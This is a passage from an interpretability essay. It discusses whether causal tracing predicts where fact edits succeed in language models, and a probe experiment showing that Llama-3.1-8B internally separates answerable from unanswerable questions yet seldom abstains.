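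Earlier work had used causal tracing to justify editing facts in the MLPs of particular layers. Hase and colleagues traced hundreds of facts in GPT-J and separately tried to overwrite each one by changing the weights at different layers. The size of the recovery at a layer had almost no relationship to whether edits there succeeded. Some edits worked well at layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

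They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped predict success in only one of these, in which the edited model had to give the correct answer even when the subject was noisy. That task closely resembles the tracing procedure, and even there the choice of layer predicted success much better.

One response is that tracing shows which activations carry a fact during one run, while an edit changes weights that affect many runs. A later layer can overwrite what an earlier one retrieved, so an edit can succeed without changing the place where the model originally stored the fact. Hase and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with accurate tracing, but it undermines using tracing to choose where to edit.

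Later work suggests that some ways of locating a fact are more useful than others. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues compared edits to components that look up a fact with edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Edits to the lookup components worked better when the question's format changed, and were harder to reverse with further training. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether edits initially succeeded, so their results don't rule out this advantage.

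Wang and Veitch found in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that well-optimised edits at random locations could be as effective as training the whole model. Successful editing or steering at a location is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour originates there.

### Knowing a question has no answer, and answering anyway

A model may not act on information even when one of its layers encodes it clearly. In a 2026 experiment, a linear probe at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, a measure that gives both groups equal weight. The unanswerable questions included subjective questions, hypothetical questions and predictions about the future. The model declined to answer only 24.4% of them.

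The model also declined to answer about 27% of the answerable questions, so its decision to abstain had little to do with whether a question had an answer. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered were slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the layer-15 direction than those it declined, so it was not mainly answering the ones that looked borderline.

These figures have two main weaknesses. First, the probe may partly detect the style or subject of the questions, because questions about opinions or the future are often worded differently from factual ones. Second, another language model, with 3 billion parameters, labeled each reply as an abstention or not, and a person checked only 15 of its labels. A reasonable, thoughtful discussion of a subjective question could count as a failure to abstain.

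The experiment didn't include steering, so it can't show whether Llama uses the layer-15 signal. Researchers could test this by pushing activations towards "unanswerable" at several layers and checking whether the model abstains more on unanswerable questions without refusing more answerable ones. A developer could also use the probe without changing the model, for example by adding a warning to replies when it detects an unanswerable question. The probe would have to work on ordinary users' questions, but the model wouldn't have to use the signal.
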